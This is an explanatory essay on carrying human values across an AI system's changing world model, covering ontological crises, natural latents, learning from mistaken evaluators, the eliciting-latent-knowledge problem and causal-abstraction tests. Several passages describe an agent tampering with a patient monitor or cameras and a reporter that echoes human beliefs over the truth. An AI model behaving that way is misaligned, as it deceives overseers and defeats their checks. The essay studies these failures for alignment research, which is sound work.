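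A developer can test a merge by asking annotators to compare responses that the model places close together, and to compare each of them with other responses. If the answers match throughout, the responses are close to perfect substitutes and merging them does little harm. If a clear majority prefers one of them, the embedding has to keep the difference, even if that exposes a cycle. A pairwise preference model can then represent the cycle, which a coarser embedding would hide.

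## Can a value be carried from one model of the world to another?

A world model that doesn't distinguish fresh milk from sour milk can't support a preference for fresh milk, just as an embedding that merges two responses can't support a preference between them. Even a model that does distinguish fresh from sour milk may represent the difference in a form nobody recognises, and that form may change as the system learns. Ontology identification therefore involves finding a person's concept in the model and tracking it as the model changes.

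### Diamonds and what they are made of

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* introduces the difficulty with a seemingly simple goal. An imaginary agent with unlimited computing power should turn as much matter as possible into diamond. In diamond, every carbon atom bonds to four other carbon atoms, so the goal is to maximize the number of such atoms. The programmers can still fail to specify this goal if they don't know what carbon ultimately consists of, or if they know but can't find carbon in the agent's model.

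Arbital illustrates the first failure with programmers who know only the physics of 1900 and build an agent to make diamond. The agent can consider only hypotheses in which the universe is made of indivisible atoms, and its utility function counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Then it observes nuclear and quantum effects. The simplest hypothesis that still fits is a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would try to make diamond in the universe outside that computer, and it isn't clear what this would lead it to do in ours.

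A sensible agent would instead conclude that carbon atoms had been atoms with six protons all along, and go on counting them. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and offers no general formula for it. The step also involves a judgment of value. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. The original goal doesn't settle whether diamond made of carbon-14 should count, because the original model had no neutrons. Arbital compares this to the question of how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities that make us care about people but lack others.

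The problem can arise when an agent discovers new physics, but also when it just finds a more efficient way to encode what it already knows. The second change would break a utility function that refers to the old encoding, and according to Arbital, it is likely to happen much earlier.

A commenter on Arbital's page objects that the problem is an artefact of the toy example, since nobody would define a real goal by hand in terms of a fixed model. The commenter argues that a system that had learned from observation what a programmer is could use the same learning process to recognise programmers under a new theory of physics. This seems right for ordinary cases, where the old examples still look alike in the new model. Relearning helps less with carbon-14, because none of the old examples show whether to count it.

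### Following a map backwards

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose utility function U is defined on the states of its model of the world. When the agent adopts a better model with different states, U is undefined on the new states, so the agent can't evaluate its plans. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

The proposed solution is a map φ that sends each new state to an old one. The utility of a new state s is then the utility of its image:

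U(φ(s)).

The map φ takes each new state to an old one, which is the opposite direction to the map h, defined at the start, from human concepts to a learned model. This direction lets us give every new state a utility, by using the utility of the old state it maps to.

If φ sends two new states to the same old state, they get the same utility, so φ must never merge states that the person would value differently. For example, a map that sends both kinds of carbon to "carbon" is harmless for someone who only wants the diamond to sparkle, but not for someone who wants to avoid radioactivity, since carbon-14 is radioactive. If φ meets this condition, a suitable U exists. Let V(s) be the value the person would give each new state s on learning about it, and let U of each old state be the V of any new state that maps to it. Since merged states have equal V, U(φ(s)) = V(s) for every new state s.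 The person's original U may still differ from this one if learning about the new model changes their mind.

We could avoid the crisis by defining utility in terms of what the agent senses, because its senses stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc gives the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which maximises the values it receives through a reward channel. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which studies an agent that revises its model of causes, treats utility as a variable in that model and suggests assuming that the agent can always observe it. De Blanc finds the sensory approach unsatisfactory, because we care about changes in the world and any signal is a proxy that the agent may manipulate. For example, an agent whose utility depends on a healthy reading on a monitor may find it easier to tamper with the monitor than to heal the patient.

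### The corridor that was longer than expected

De Blanc tests the idea on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

We can ask for an exact map from the five cells to the four. It should satisfy two conditions:

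- a new cell and its image look the same to the agent;
- moving and then translating gives the same cell as translating and then moving.

No such map exists. The left end of the new corridor must map to old cell 1, the only old cell that looks like a left end. Moving right from there takes the agent to new cell 2, so new cell 2 must map to old cell 2. By the same reasoning, new cell 3 must map to old cell 3 and new cell 4 to old cell 4. But new cell 4 looks like a middle cell and old cell 4 looks like the right end, which breaks the first condition.

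Making the map probabilistic doesn't help, because new cell 1 must still map to old cell 1 with probability 1, and each move right then determines where the next cell maps. A map from the old corridor to the new one fails in the same way, because old cell 4 would have to map to new cell 4.

So de Blanc looks for the best approximation, using a pair of probabilistic maps, one in each direction. To judge a pair, we predict the effect of each action in one model by translating the state into the other model, acting there and translating back. We then compare the result with the first model's own prediction, and do the same for what the agent will see. The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which extends the cost D(p, q) of a wrong preference forecast to more than two outcomes. A program started from random maps and made small improvements until none helped. It found several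 different stopping points, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility of new cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should go to the right end, as common sense suggests. The value carries over even though no exact map exists between the two models, because it depends only on being at the right end, which looks the same in both.

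A goal that depends on the middle of the corridor doesn't carry over as well. Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand in old cell 3, which was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left. The same map gives new cell 4 a utility of 1 and new cell 3 a utility of 0.496, so the agent would stand one step from the right end. But if the goal was to be two steps from the left end, the agent should stand in new cell 3.

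De Blanc notes that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true of the ends, and of the old middle cells about 85% of the time. But an agent in new cell 3 returns there only 27.6% of the time, so the translation loses most of the information about that cell. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. On larger models, many different maps may fit about equally well, and we would still need a way to choose among them.

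### Concepts that carry over to any model

De Blanc's method starts with two known models. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which concepts are sure to carry over to a model we have never seen. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, meaning one that the agent does not observe directly. Call Alice's A and Bob's B. The theorem assumes that

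- the agents agree on how to divide the observations into X₁ and X₂;
- they give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability;
- each agent's latent explains the whole connection between the parts, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know A, and also once we know B.

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent, A, is a function of Bob's latent, B, so that anyone who knows B could in principle work out A. The third assumption, called mediation, is the only constraint on B.

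She has this guarantee if and only if A is also redundant, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine A on their own. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

For example, suppose someone secretly picks either a pair of red dice or a pair of blue dice and rolls one die in each of two rooms. X₁ and X₂ are the colour and number in each room. The colour is a natural latent because we can learn it from either room and, once we know it, seeing one room tells us nothing more about the other. Bob might use a strange latent, such as the colour together with the number in the first room. This also explains the connection between the rooms, and we can still recover the colour from it.

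To prove that a natural latent always gives the guarantee, note that redundancy lets us compute A from either part:

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Suppose Bob's latent has a particular value b, and let p be the probability that A then has some value a.

1. The event f₁(X₁) = a has probability p, and so does the event f₂(X₂) = a.
2. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given b, so both events happen with probability p².
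3. But the two functions always agree, so the events happen together or not at all. Both therefore happen with probability p.
4. It follows that p = p², so p is 0 or 1.

Knowing b thus makes the value of A certain, which means that A is a function of B.

For the converse, suppose A is a function of every latent that Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know X₁. So A must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so A must be a function of X₂ too. A therefore satisfies redundancy, and we assumed mediation from the start, so A is a natural latent.

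The theorem also implies that if A and B are both natural latents for the same two parts, each is a function of the other, so they differ only in their labels. A value that depends only on A can therefore be carried over to B. If A = g(B), the utility U(A) becomes U(g(B)), as in de Blanc's construction, and g can't merge states that differ in A. But the theorem only guarantees that g exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to find out which words go with which latents.

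### Temperature and coins

Exact natural latents are rare, because each of the two parts of the world must perfectly determine some common quantity, and the parts must be independent given that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove an approximate version. If mediation holds exactly and each part leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about A, then any latent Bob might use leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about it. The post *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* re-proves the underlying result without their diagrams.

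Temperature is the main example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, we can measure the temperature very precisely from a modest chunk of the gas, and any other chunk gives almost the same answer. Collisions scramble the detailed motions of the molecules, so chunks that are far enough apart are approximately independent given the temperature. If an agent predicts the gas equally well, and its latents explain the whole connection between distant chunks, we can therefore work out the temperature from those latents, even if the agent has no word for temperature.

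A second example shows the size of the error. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails won, and then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 tosses. Given the bias, the two batches are independent. The same side nearly always wins both, so the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first winner on average. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the winner to within about 0.12 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of possible coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, for which the winner is hard to predict.

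The winner is redundant but isn't a natural latent, because knowing which side won doesn't make the batches independent. If heads won 900 to 100 in the first batch, heads will probably win by a wide margin in the second. The bias itself is closer to a natural latent. For a die of unknown bias, Wentworth and Lorell suggest dividing 1,000 rolls into two groups of 500, each of which gives nearly the same estimate of the bias. Rounding the bias too coarsely leaves some of the connection between the groups unexplained, but 500 rolls can't determine it to many decimal places.

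### Are wellbeing and fairness like temperature?

Whether a patient is alive is nearly a natural latent. Pulse, breathing and brain activity each reveal it, and it explains much of the correlation between them. Wellbeing is harder to infer. Suppose a patient's wellbeing is equally likely to be good or poor, and a doctor and a friend each judge it correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Wellbeing then explains all of the correlation between their judgments, but each judgment leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem therefore only guarantees that another agent's latent leaves at most 0.94 bits, which is nearly useless because there was only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with.

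More evidence could help, as it did for the die. If each part of the data contained nine such judgments instead of one, the uncertainty would fall from 0.47 bits to about 0.005, and the guarantee would be within 0.01 bits. This requires the errors to be independent, but the signs of wellbeing often share other causes. A stoical patient hides pain from both the doctor and the friend, and poverty affects both diet and housing. We could add stoicism and income to the latent to restore independence, but the result would no longer be wellbeing. Wellbeing may also consist of several things, such as health, mood and a sense of purpose, and a person can have one without the others. A medical record that reveals someone's health may be poor evidence of their mood or sense of purpose.

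Fairness poses a different difficulty because it is a relation between the slices of a cake and the claims of the people who receive them, so the size of one slice doesn't tell us whether the cake was divided fairly. We could instead let X₁ and X₂ be two groups' judgments about whether a division is fair. If the groups use the same concept of fairness, that concept might be a natural latent in their judgments. But the latent would represent what people call fair, including any mistake the groups share. If the groups disagree about what is fair, neither group's judgments determine the other group's concept, and redundancy fails.

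*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the boundaries of high-level concepts have repeatedly changed as people found better explanations, although good concepts are easy to align across minds. A concept may therefore have a stable core and an unstable edge. Most people can recognise severe suffering in many ways, so it probably comes closer to meeting Wentworth and Lorell's conditions than wellbeing as a whole does.

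The assumption that the agents agree on their predictions is also hard to meet. If an AI system detects signs of disease in a scan that doctors consider normal, it assigns different probabilities than they do to what happens next, and the theorem doesn't cover those observations. Yet these are the cases in which people would most like to know what the system has found. The theorem may still apply to other observations that both predict equally well.

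If the conditions fail, wellbeing is not guaranteed to carry over to every possible model. It may still carry over to a particular one, especially one that learned from human writing, but that has to be tested empirically.

### Interpreting feedback from mistaken evaluators

So far we have assumed that the person's values are known and only need to be translated. But developers usually have to infer values from feedback, and the people giving it can misunderstand what they are judging. In one early experiment, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes believed it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. An evaluator's approval is then evidence that grasping the ball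 is good.

They describe each behaviour by the strengths of a set of features. A vector of weights R says how much the evaluator likes each feature, and the true value of a behaviour ξ is the weighted sum

G(ξ) = λ(ξ) · R,

where λ(ξ) lists the actual strengths of the features. The evaluator makes an observation o and gives it the rating ε(o) · R, where ε(o) lists the strengths that the evaluator believes are present. We assume that we know λ and ε but not R.

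Ratings determine the true value of every behaviour if each λ(ξ) is a sum of multiples of the vectors ε(o). For example, if λ(ξ) = 2ε(o₁) − ε(o₂), then G(ξ) is twice the rating for o₁ minus the rating for o₂. The condition is also necessary if we have no prior knowledge of R, because otherwise we could change R in a way that alters some G(ξ) but leaves every rating the same.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates four stories.

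| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Doubling story 2 gives a non-linear plot of strength 2, moral lessons of strength 2 and a rating of 2. Story 4 is the same except that it has one more unit of non-linear plot and a rating of 4, so each unit of non-linear plot is worth 2. Since story 2 has one unit of each feature and a rating of 1, moral lessons are worth −1. The other two stories give values of −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four ratings are enough to predict how much the child will like any story, provided these are the only features that matter and their values add up.

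In a second example, the evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. The ratings therefore contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a positive weight on vulnerabilities fits them as well as a negative one. A system that learned the positive weight would put vulnerabilities in its code on purpose.

We can solve this problem by adding a piece of code with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice. Suppose the code with the hidden vulnerability gets a rating of 2 because it looks valid, and the same kind of code with a visible vulnerability gets −3. A vulnerability therefore lowers the rating by 5, so we can correct the first rating from 2 to −3. This works even if the evaluator never discovers the mistake, as long as we know the evaluator made it.

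### Linear ontology translations

Nobody has a list of the features people use. Lang and Forré therefore consider replacing the human's features with those of another model, such as an AI system's. Write λ̂ and ε̂ for the actual and believed strengths of the new features. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that turns the new features into the human ones:

Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every behaviour ξ.

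It must also translate beliefs correctly, so that Ψε̂(o) = ε(o) for every observation. If such a matrix exists, the new features can express any values that the human features can. We only need to give them the weights R̂ = ΨᵀR, where Ψᵀ is the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The true values are unchanged, because

λ̂(ξ) · ΨᵀR = Ψλ̂(ξ) · R = λ(ξ) · R,

and the same calculation works for the ratings.

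We don't need to know Ψ. If it exists and the ratings determine every value in terms of the new features, then any weights that fit the ratings give the right values. This is attractive because nobody has to write down the human ontology or identify which parts of the AI system's model correspond to it.

The drawback of richer features is that more weights must be determined. Suppose the human feature "vulnerability" is the sum of three of the AI system's features: memory errors, injection flaws and exposed passwords. One visible vulnerability of any kind determines the weight for all three if we use the human's features, but the ratings must cover each kind separately if we use the AI system's. If no evaluator notices an exposed password, a harmful weight for that feature still fits the ratings. With thousands of independent features, we would need at least as many suitable ratings.

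Prior knowledge can reduce that number. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* gives the example of a robot hand that can press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid only from below and doesn't care about the scene's orientation. If the model allows a different reward for each of the 16 arrangements of hand and button, the feedback leaves some values undetermined. If we require arrangements that are rotations or reflections of each other to have the same reward, and allow a reward only for pressing the button, the feedback determines every value.

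A linear translation also requires the human's features to be weighted sums of the AI system's features, and the evaluator's values to be weighted sums of the human's features. The second requirement rules out the person whose ranking of truthfulness and kindness failed double cancellation, unless we add a feature for the combination of the two. A single feature called "goodness" can represent any values, but we would already have to know the values to say how much goodness each behaviour contains.

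The hardest part may be obtaining ε̂, which uses the AI system's terms to describe the evaluator's mistaken beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models to provide it. They are somewhat encouraged by sparse autoencoders, networks that map a language model's internal vectors to features that people can often interpret.

We can also infer an agent's unknown model of the world from its known values. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem about an agent whose utility function we know. We change variables in its environment or hide some of its observations, and see how it responds. If the agent still does nearly as well as possible after every such change, we can infer an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility from its choices. The error shrinks to zero as the agent's performance approaches the best possible. Each method requires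 us to know either the agent's values or its beliefs in advance, so neither can recover both together.

### Giving utility to propositions

De Blanc's corridor agent assigned utility to cells, and the cells changed. If we had attached the utility to the proposition "I am at the right end", we would not have needed to translate it, because both models contain that proposition. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory in which all utilities belong to propositions, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for it. Easwaran explains in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that Jeffrey, like Savage, starts from preferences that satisfy certain axioms.

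In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, every proposition with a positive probability has a desirability. If X and Y can't both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of theirs, weighted by probability:

U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Suppose a patient's recovery at home has probability 0.3 and desirability 10, and recovery in hospital has probability 0.1 and desirability 6. The desirability of "the patient recovers" is (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 6)/(0.3 + 0.1) = 9. We can calculate this without a complete description of the world. The theory allows us to divide every proposition into more detailed ones without ever reaching a most detailed level.

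*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) uses the Jeffrey–Bolker theory to argue against the view that a rational agent's utility must be a computable function of complete physical states of the universe. On that view, an agent that cares about beauty or consciousness needs a utility function that can detect them in an arrangement of particles. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, a table and a quark have equal standing, since the agent infers both from its experience.

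Demski also shows that some simple preferences can't be computed from complete states. Suppose an agent gets 10 for pressing a button on any day and −10 if it never does. We can write a history of the universe as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program that looks for the 1 will run forever if there isn't one, because no finite part of the string shows that the agent will never press the button. But an agent that uses propositions needs only a probability that it will ever press the button. If this is 50%, the desirability of its situation is 0, and it can update the estimate each day.

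The theory still needs a map between models. A system can act on the desirability of "the patient recovers" only if something in its model corresponds to recovery. De Blanc's φ would supply this when each new state has a definite image, because we could match an old proposition with the set of new states that φ sends into it. But we only need to match the propositions that matter to the person, which is a weaker requirement than matching every state. For example, the right end of the corridor has an exact counterpart even though the cells as a whole do not.

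The averaging rule also doesn't determine the desirability of newly distinguished outcomes. Suppose we learn that recovery at home, with its desirability of 10, can occur with or without lasting pain. Recovery without pain has probability 0.2 and recovery with pain has probability 0.1. Desirabilities of 11 and 8 satisfy the rule, but so do 12 and 6, since both pairs average to 10 when weighted by probability. The rule therefore doesn't determine how much the pain matters, just as the old definition of diamond didn't determine how to treat carbon-14.

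Preferences also don't determine probabilities and desirabilities separately. Suppose a treatment has a 50% chance of working, with desirability 1 if it works and −1 if it fails. If we change the chance to 75% and the desirabilities to 2/3 and −2, the average is still 0 and the preference order is the same. We can adjust every other proposition in the same way, multiplying its probability by 1 + U/2, where U is its desirability, and dividing U by the same amount, as long as every U is above −2. So we may not be able to tell from preferences alone how optimistic someone is about a treatment or how much they fear its failure.

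A reviewer of Demski's essay agrees that ontology is a real problem but considers the Jeffrey–Bolker theory at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirabilities, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. Demski hopes to use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements that an agent hasn't yet been able to prove or refute. The agent could then revise its estimates of value in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit. But Demski acknowledges that this constraint still allows an agent to keep putting off pressing the button while believing that it will press it one day.

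## If several translations fit the evidence, which is right?

Even if a map from a machine's concepts to ours exists, other maps may fit our observations equally well. These maps can differ in important ways, since one may match a concept to kindness while another matches the same concept to power. By contrast, two sets of reward scores that fit the same comparisons may differ only in harmless ways, such as a change of unit.

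### Forty ways to label a circle

Psychologists often arrange human values in a circle, with values that go together, such as kindness and loyalty, close to each other and values that conflict, such as kindness and power, on opposite sides. Researchers have looked for the same circle inside language models. Suppose twenty values are evenly spaced around such a circle, and we find twenty points in a language model's embeddings that also form an evenly spaced circle. We want to match values to points so that all the distances agree.

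We can match kindness to any of the twenty points. The next value along must then go to one of the two points beside kindness. After that, each remaining value has only one possible place, because only one point lies at the right distance from the first two. So 20 × 2 = 40 maps preserve every distance, of which 20 are rotations and 20 are reflections. If one of the 40 is right, another differs from it by a half-turn and matches every value to its opposite's point. A system that used the half-turned map would pursue power when we asked for kindness, and we could not detect the mistake by measuring distances.

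Any structure with symmetries causes this problem. A symmetry is a rearrangement of a structure that preserves all its relations. If a map h is faithful, rearranging the human concepts by a symmetry and then applying h also gives a faithful map. And if two one-to-one maps between the same structures are both faithful, following one forwards and the other backwards gives a symmetry. So there are exactly as many one-to-one faithful maps as there are symmetries. On the circle, "kindness is opposite to power" is meaningful because it holds under all 40 maps, but "this point is kindness" is not meaningful because it holds under only some of them.

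Labels can remove the ambiguity. If we know which point is kindness, only two of the 40 maps remain, and they are mirror images of each other. Labelling a second point leaves only one map, unless that point is directly opposite kindness, because both maps send the opposite point to the same place. Algebraists call the symmetries that leave a point in place its stabiliser, and *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) uses stabilisers in this way to work out what a network's representation leaves undetermined.

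Uneven spacing can also remove the ambiguity, but only if the unevenness is larger than the measurement error. Neighbours on the even circle are 18 degrees apart. If the true gaps range from 17 to 19 degrees and we can measure them only to within 3 degrees, all 40 maps fit about equally well.

### Two ways to answer a question

Labels can't identify the right translation if a wrong one also agrees with all of them. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a case where this could happen. An AI system predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The system's internal state may contain information about the tampering even though the footage doesn't show it. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model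 of the world and a person's.

To get at the information, developers could train a second network, called a reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions in plain language. Suppose the question is whether a diamond is still in its vault. Let s be a state of the machine's model and v(s) the footage it predicts. Christiano describes two reporters that the training might produce:

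- The direct translator converts s into the matching state c(s) of a person's model of the world, and answers from c(s).
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching v(s), and answers from that belief. In the words of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it "correctly translates the observations" and then infers everything else as a person would.

| What happens | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
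| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays in the vault | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | Empty vault | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

The human simulator gives the person's answer by construction. The direct translator gives the true answer, as long as the machine's model is accurate. The two reporters agree wherever the person's label is correct, so no number of correct labels can distinguish them. Incorrect labels favor the simulator, because it matches them and the translator doesn't.

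Training may then produce whichever reporter is simpler to learn. Christiano suspects that this could be the simulator, because the translator needs the map c, which may be very complicated, while the simulator only needs a model of how people interpret what they see. He admits that this argument is shaky. Lang and Forré's method for learning from mistaken evaluators avoids the problem only by assuming that we already know what the evaluators believed.

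Several people have proposed ways to favour the translator. The simulator ignores everything that doesn't affect the footage, so a developer might reward reporters whose answers vary more with the machine's internal state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which a simulator uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations consistent with the footage. Its answers would then vary a great deal without becoming more accurate.

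Christiano considered using continuity instead. A state in which someone has faked the footage perfectly is close to states in which the fake has a visible flaw. The translator maps all of these to "fake footage", but the simulator's answer jumps from "the diamond is there" to "something is wrong with the camera". We could require, as de Blanc did for the corridor, that changing a state and translating it give the same result in either order. But we would have to know which change in the machine's state corresponds to "the camera turns slightly to the left", which is another translation problem.

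Better evidence can rule out some translations, but not all of them. If an inspector opens the vault and labels the faked case "no", that label rules out a reporter that simulates someone who only watches the footage. A reporter that simulates the inspector still fits the label, and it will give wrong answers wherever the inspector can be fooled.

### Extending a concept beyond the labelled cases

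There is an argument that finding the right reporter from a limited set of labels would take information that the labels don't contain. Suppose we had a method that, given correct labels for some set of easy cases, always finds a reporter with two properties:

- it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no";
- it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

The new "yes" must be correct, so we can add that case to the easy set and run the method again. If the method also works on every larger set, the process can stop only when no cases are left. The final reporter would then answer the question correctly in every case.

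Some of those cases depend on how far we want a concept to extend. If surgery turned a pet dog into an exact mirror image of itself, down to its molecules, every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its reversed molecules would keep it from living on any food on Earth. We wouldn't want a reporter to call this dog healthy. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. This difference depends on what we value in dogs and in diamonds, and it is hard to see how the method could have learned it from the labels, which recorded only plain facts about easy cases.

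The argument's proponents say it isn't an impossibility proof. They haven't shown that the process ever reaches all the cases, and a method could add one new case per round forever without reaching the mirrored dog. Critics also object that the argument assumes its conclusion, because assuming that the method works on every larger set includes assuming that it can handle the disputed cases. They would let the reporter answer "ambiguous" and have the system choose plans with clear outcomes. After all, whether the diamond is behind the faked footage is a clear question, even though people can't answer it by watching.

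The reply to the critics is that a reporter also needs knowledge of our values to decide when to answer "ambiguous". Turning the dog around and mirroring it are both simple geometric operations, but only mirroring is fatal. The critics seem right that a reporter could handle many clear cases without settling the disputed ones. But the rule for when it should answer "ambiguous" has to come from something other than the labels.

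### Newman's objection

When labels don't settle which map is right, we could also require the map to preserve every relation among our concepts. This requirement can be much weaker than it sounds, so it may not narrow the choice to one map. An objection that the mathematician Max Newman published in 1928 explains why.

Bertrand Russell argued that perception gives us knowledge only of the structure of the external world, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what the things or the relations are. Newman replied, and Russell conceded, that if the relations can be any relations, such knowledge amounts to little more than knowing how many things there are. Given n things related in some pattern and any other n things, we can pair them off in any way and define a new relation that holds between two of the new things exactly when the old relation holds between their partners. The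 new things then have the same structure as the old ones.

The same trick works on a neural network. A drug acts on a disease, and the disease acts on a patient. We can match any three neurons, say numbers 5, 80 and 212, to the drug, the disease and the patient, and define a relation S that holds from 5 to 80, from 80 to 212, and nowhere else. The matching is then faithful, but we have learned only that the network has at least three neurons.

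If we could invent the relation for the twenty values in the same way, all of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ one-to-one matchings would be faithful. Only 40 are faithful if the relation has to be distance in the model's own embeddings, so almost all of the constraint comes from fixing the relation in advance.

Philosophers of mind have had a similar dispute about computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost anything carries out almost any computation if doing so requires only some mapping from physical states to the computation's states. David Chalmers answered that the causal relations among an object's parts must also match the computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) turn this answer into a precise definition that researchers can test on neural networks.

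### Testing a map by intervention

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's state so that changing a part has the effect the algorithm predicts. Take the task of looking at two pairs of shapes and answering "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm computes three things in turn:

- B₁, whether the first two shapes are the same;
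- B₂, whether the last two shapes are the same;
- the output, which is "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

To test whether a network works this way, we run it once on an input where the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no", and once on an input where the first pair doesn't match. We then copy the part of the state that supposedly contains B₁ from the second run into the first. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change to "yes", since its state now represents neither pair as matching. The share of such swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short.

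A trained network rarely keeps a variable in a single neuron. Researchers therefore use an invertible function, called an alignment map, to rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates, convert the result back, and let the network finish its calculation. In practice, they train the alignment map to make the swaps succeed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one map usually works, even for a given network and a given algorithm.

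### Any algorithm fits almost any network

This test looks much harder to pass than Newman's, because it involves the network's actual behaviour under intervention. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

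- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron in a suitable order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

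Most of these are mild. Nikolaou and colleagues' result that language models almost surely give different texts different embeddings supports the second.

The proof constructs the alignment map one layer at a time.

1. The activations that actually occur are countable, but the real numbers are not. We can therefore choose new coordinates in which every single coordinate has a different value for every activation that occurs. Each coordinate works like a serial number for the whole input.
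2. Assign one coordinate to each of the algorithm's variables. Since the coordinate identifies the input, we can look up what value the variable should have.
3. If nobody makes a swap, converting back returns the original activation, and the network gives the correct answer because it solves the task.
4. A swap combines serial numbers from different inputs. If the combination never occurs naturally, we are free to decide which activation it converts back to. We choose one that makes the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. Suitable activations can't run out, because there are uncountably many for each output and we need only countably many.

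The alignment map alone determines the output. It contains a complete table of what the algorithm would do after every swap, and uses the rest of the network only to produce the output listed in that table.

Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps of different complexity to test whether this happens in practice. They used a small three-layer network that solved the shape-pair task, with lists of numbers instead of shapes, more than 99% of the time. When they allowed only linear maps, swap accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the equality variables are easier to find early in the network. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so this apparent difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

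They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. The models came from the Pythia family and had 31 million to 410 million parameters; only the larger ones learn the task. Non-linear maps reached perfect swap accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. For the largest model, the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

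The theorem doesn't cover the random networks, because they don't solve the task. The results for those networks are separate evidence, and in one respect they are more worrying than the theorem, because a researcher who saw only the swap accuracy would conclude that a network was using an algorithm for a task it can't do.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map. One algorithm for the shape-pair task copies the first item and does everything else in the last step. Swap accuracy for this algorithm stayed at about 50% for every kind of map. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, probably because it wasn't large enough to store the required table.

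### Should the map be linear?

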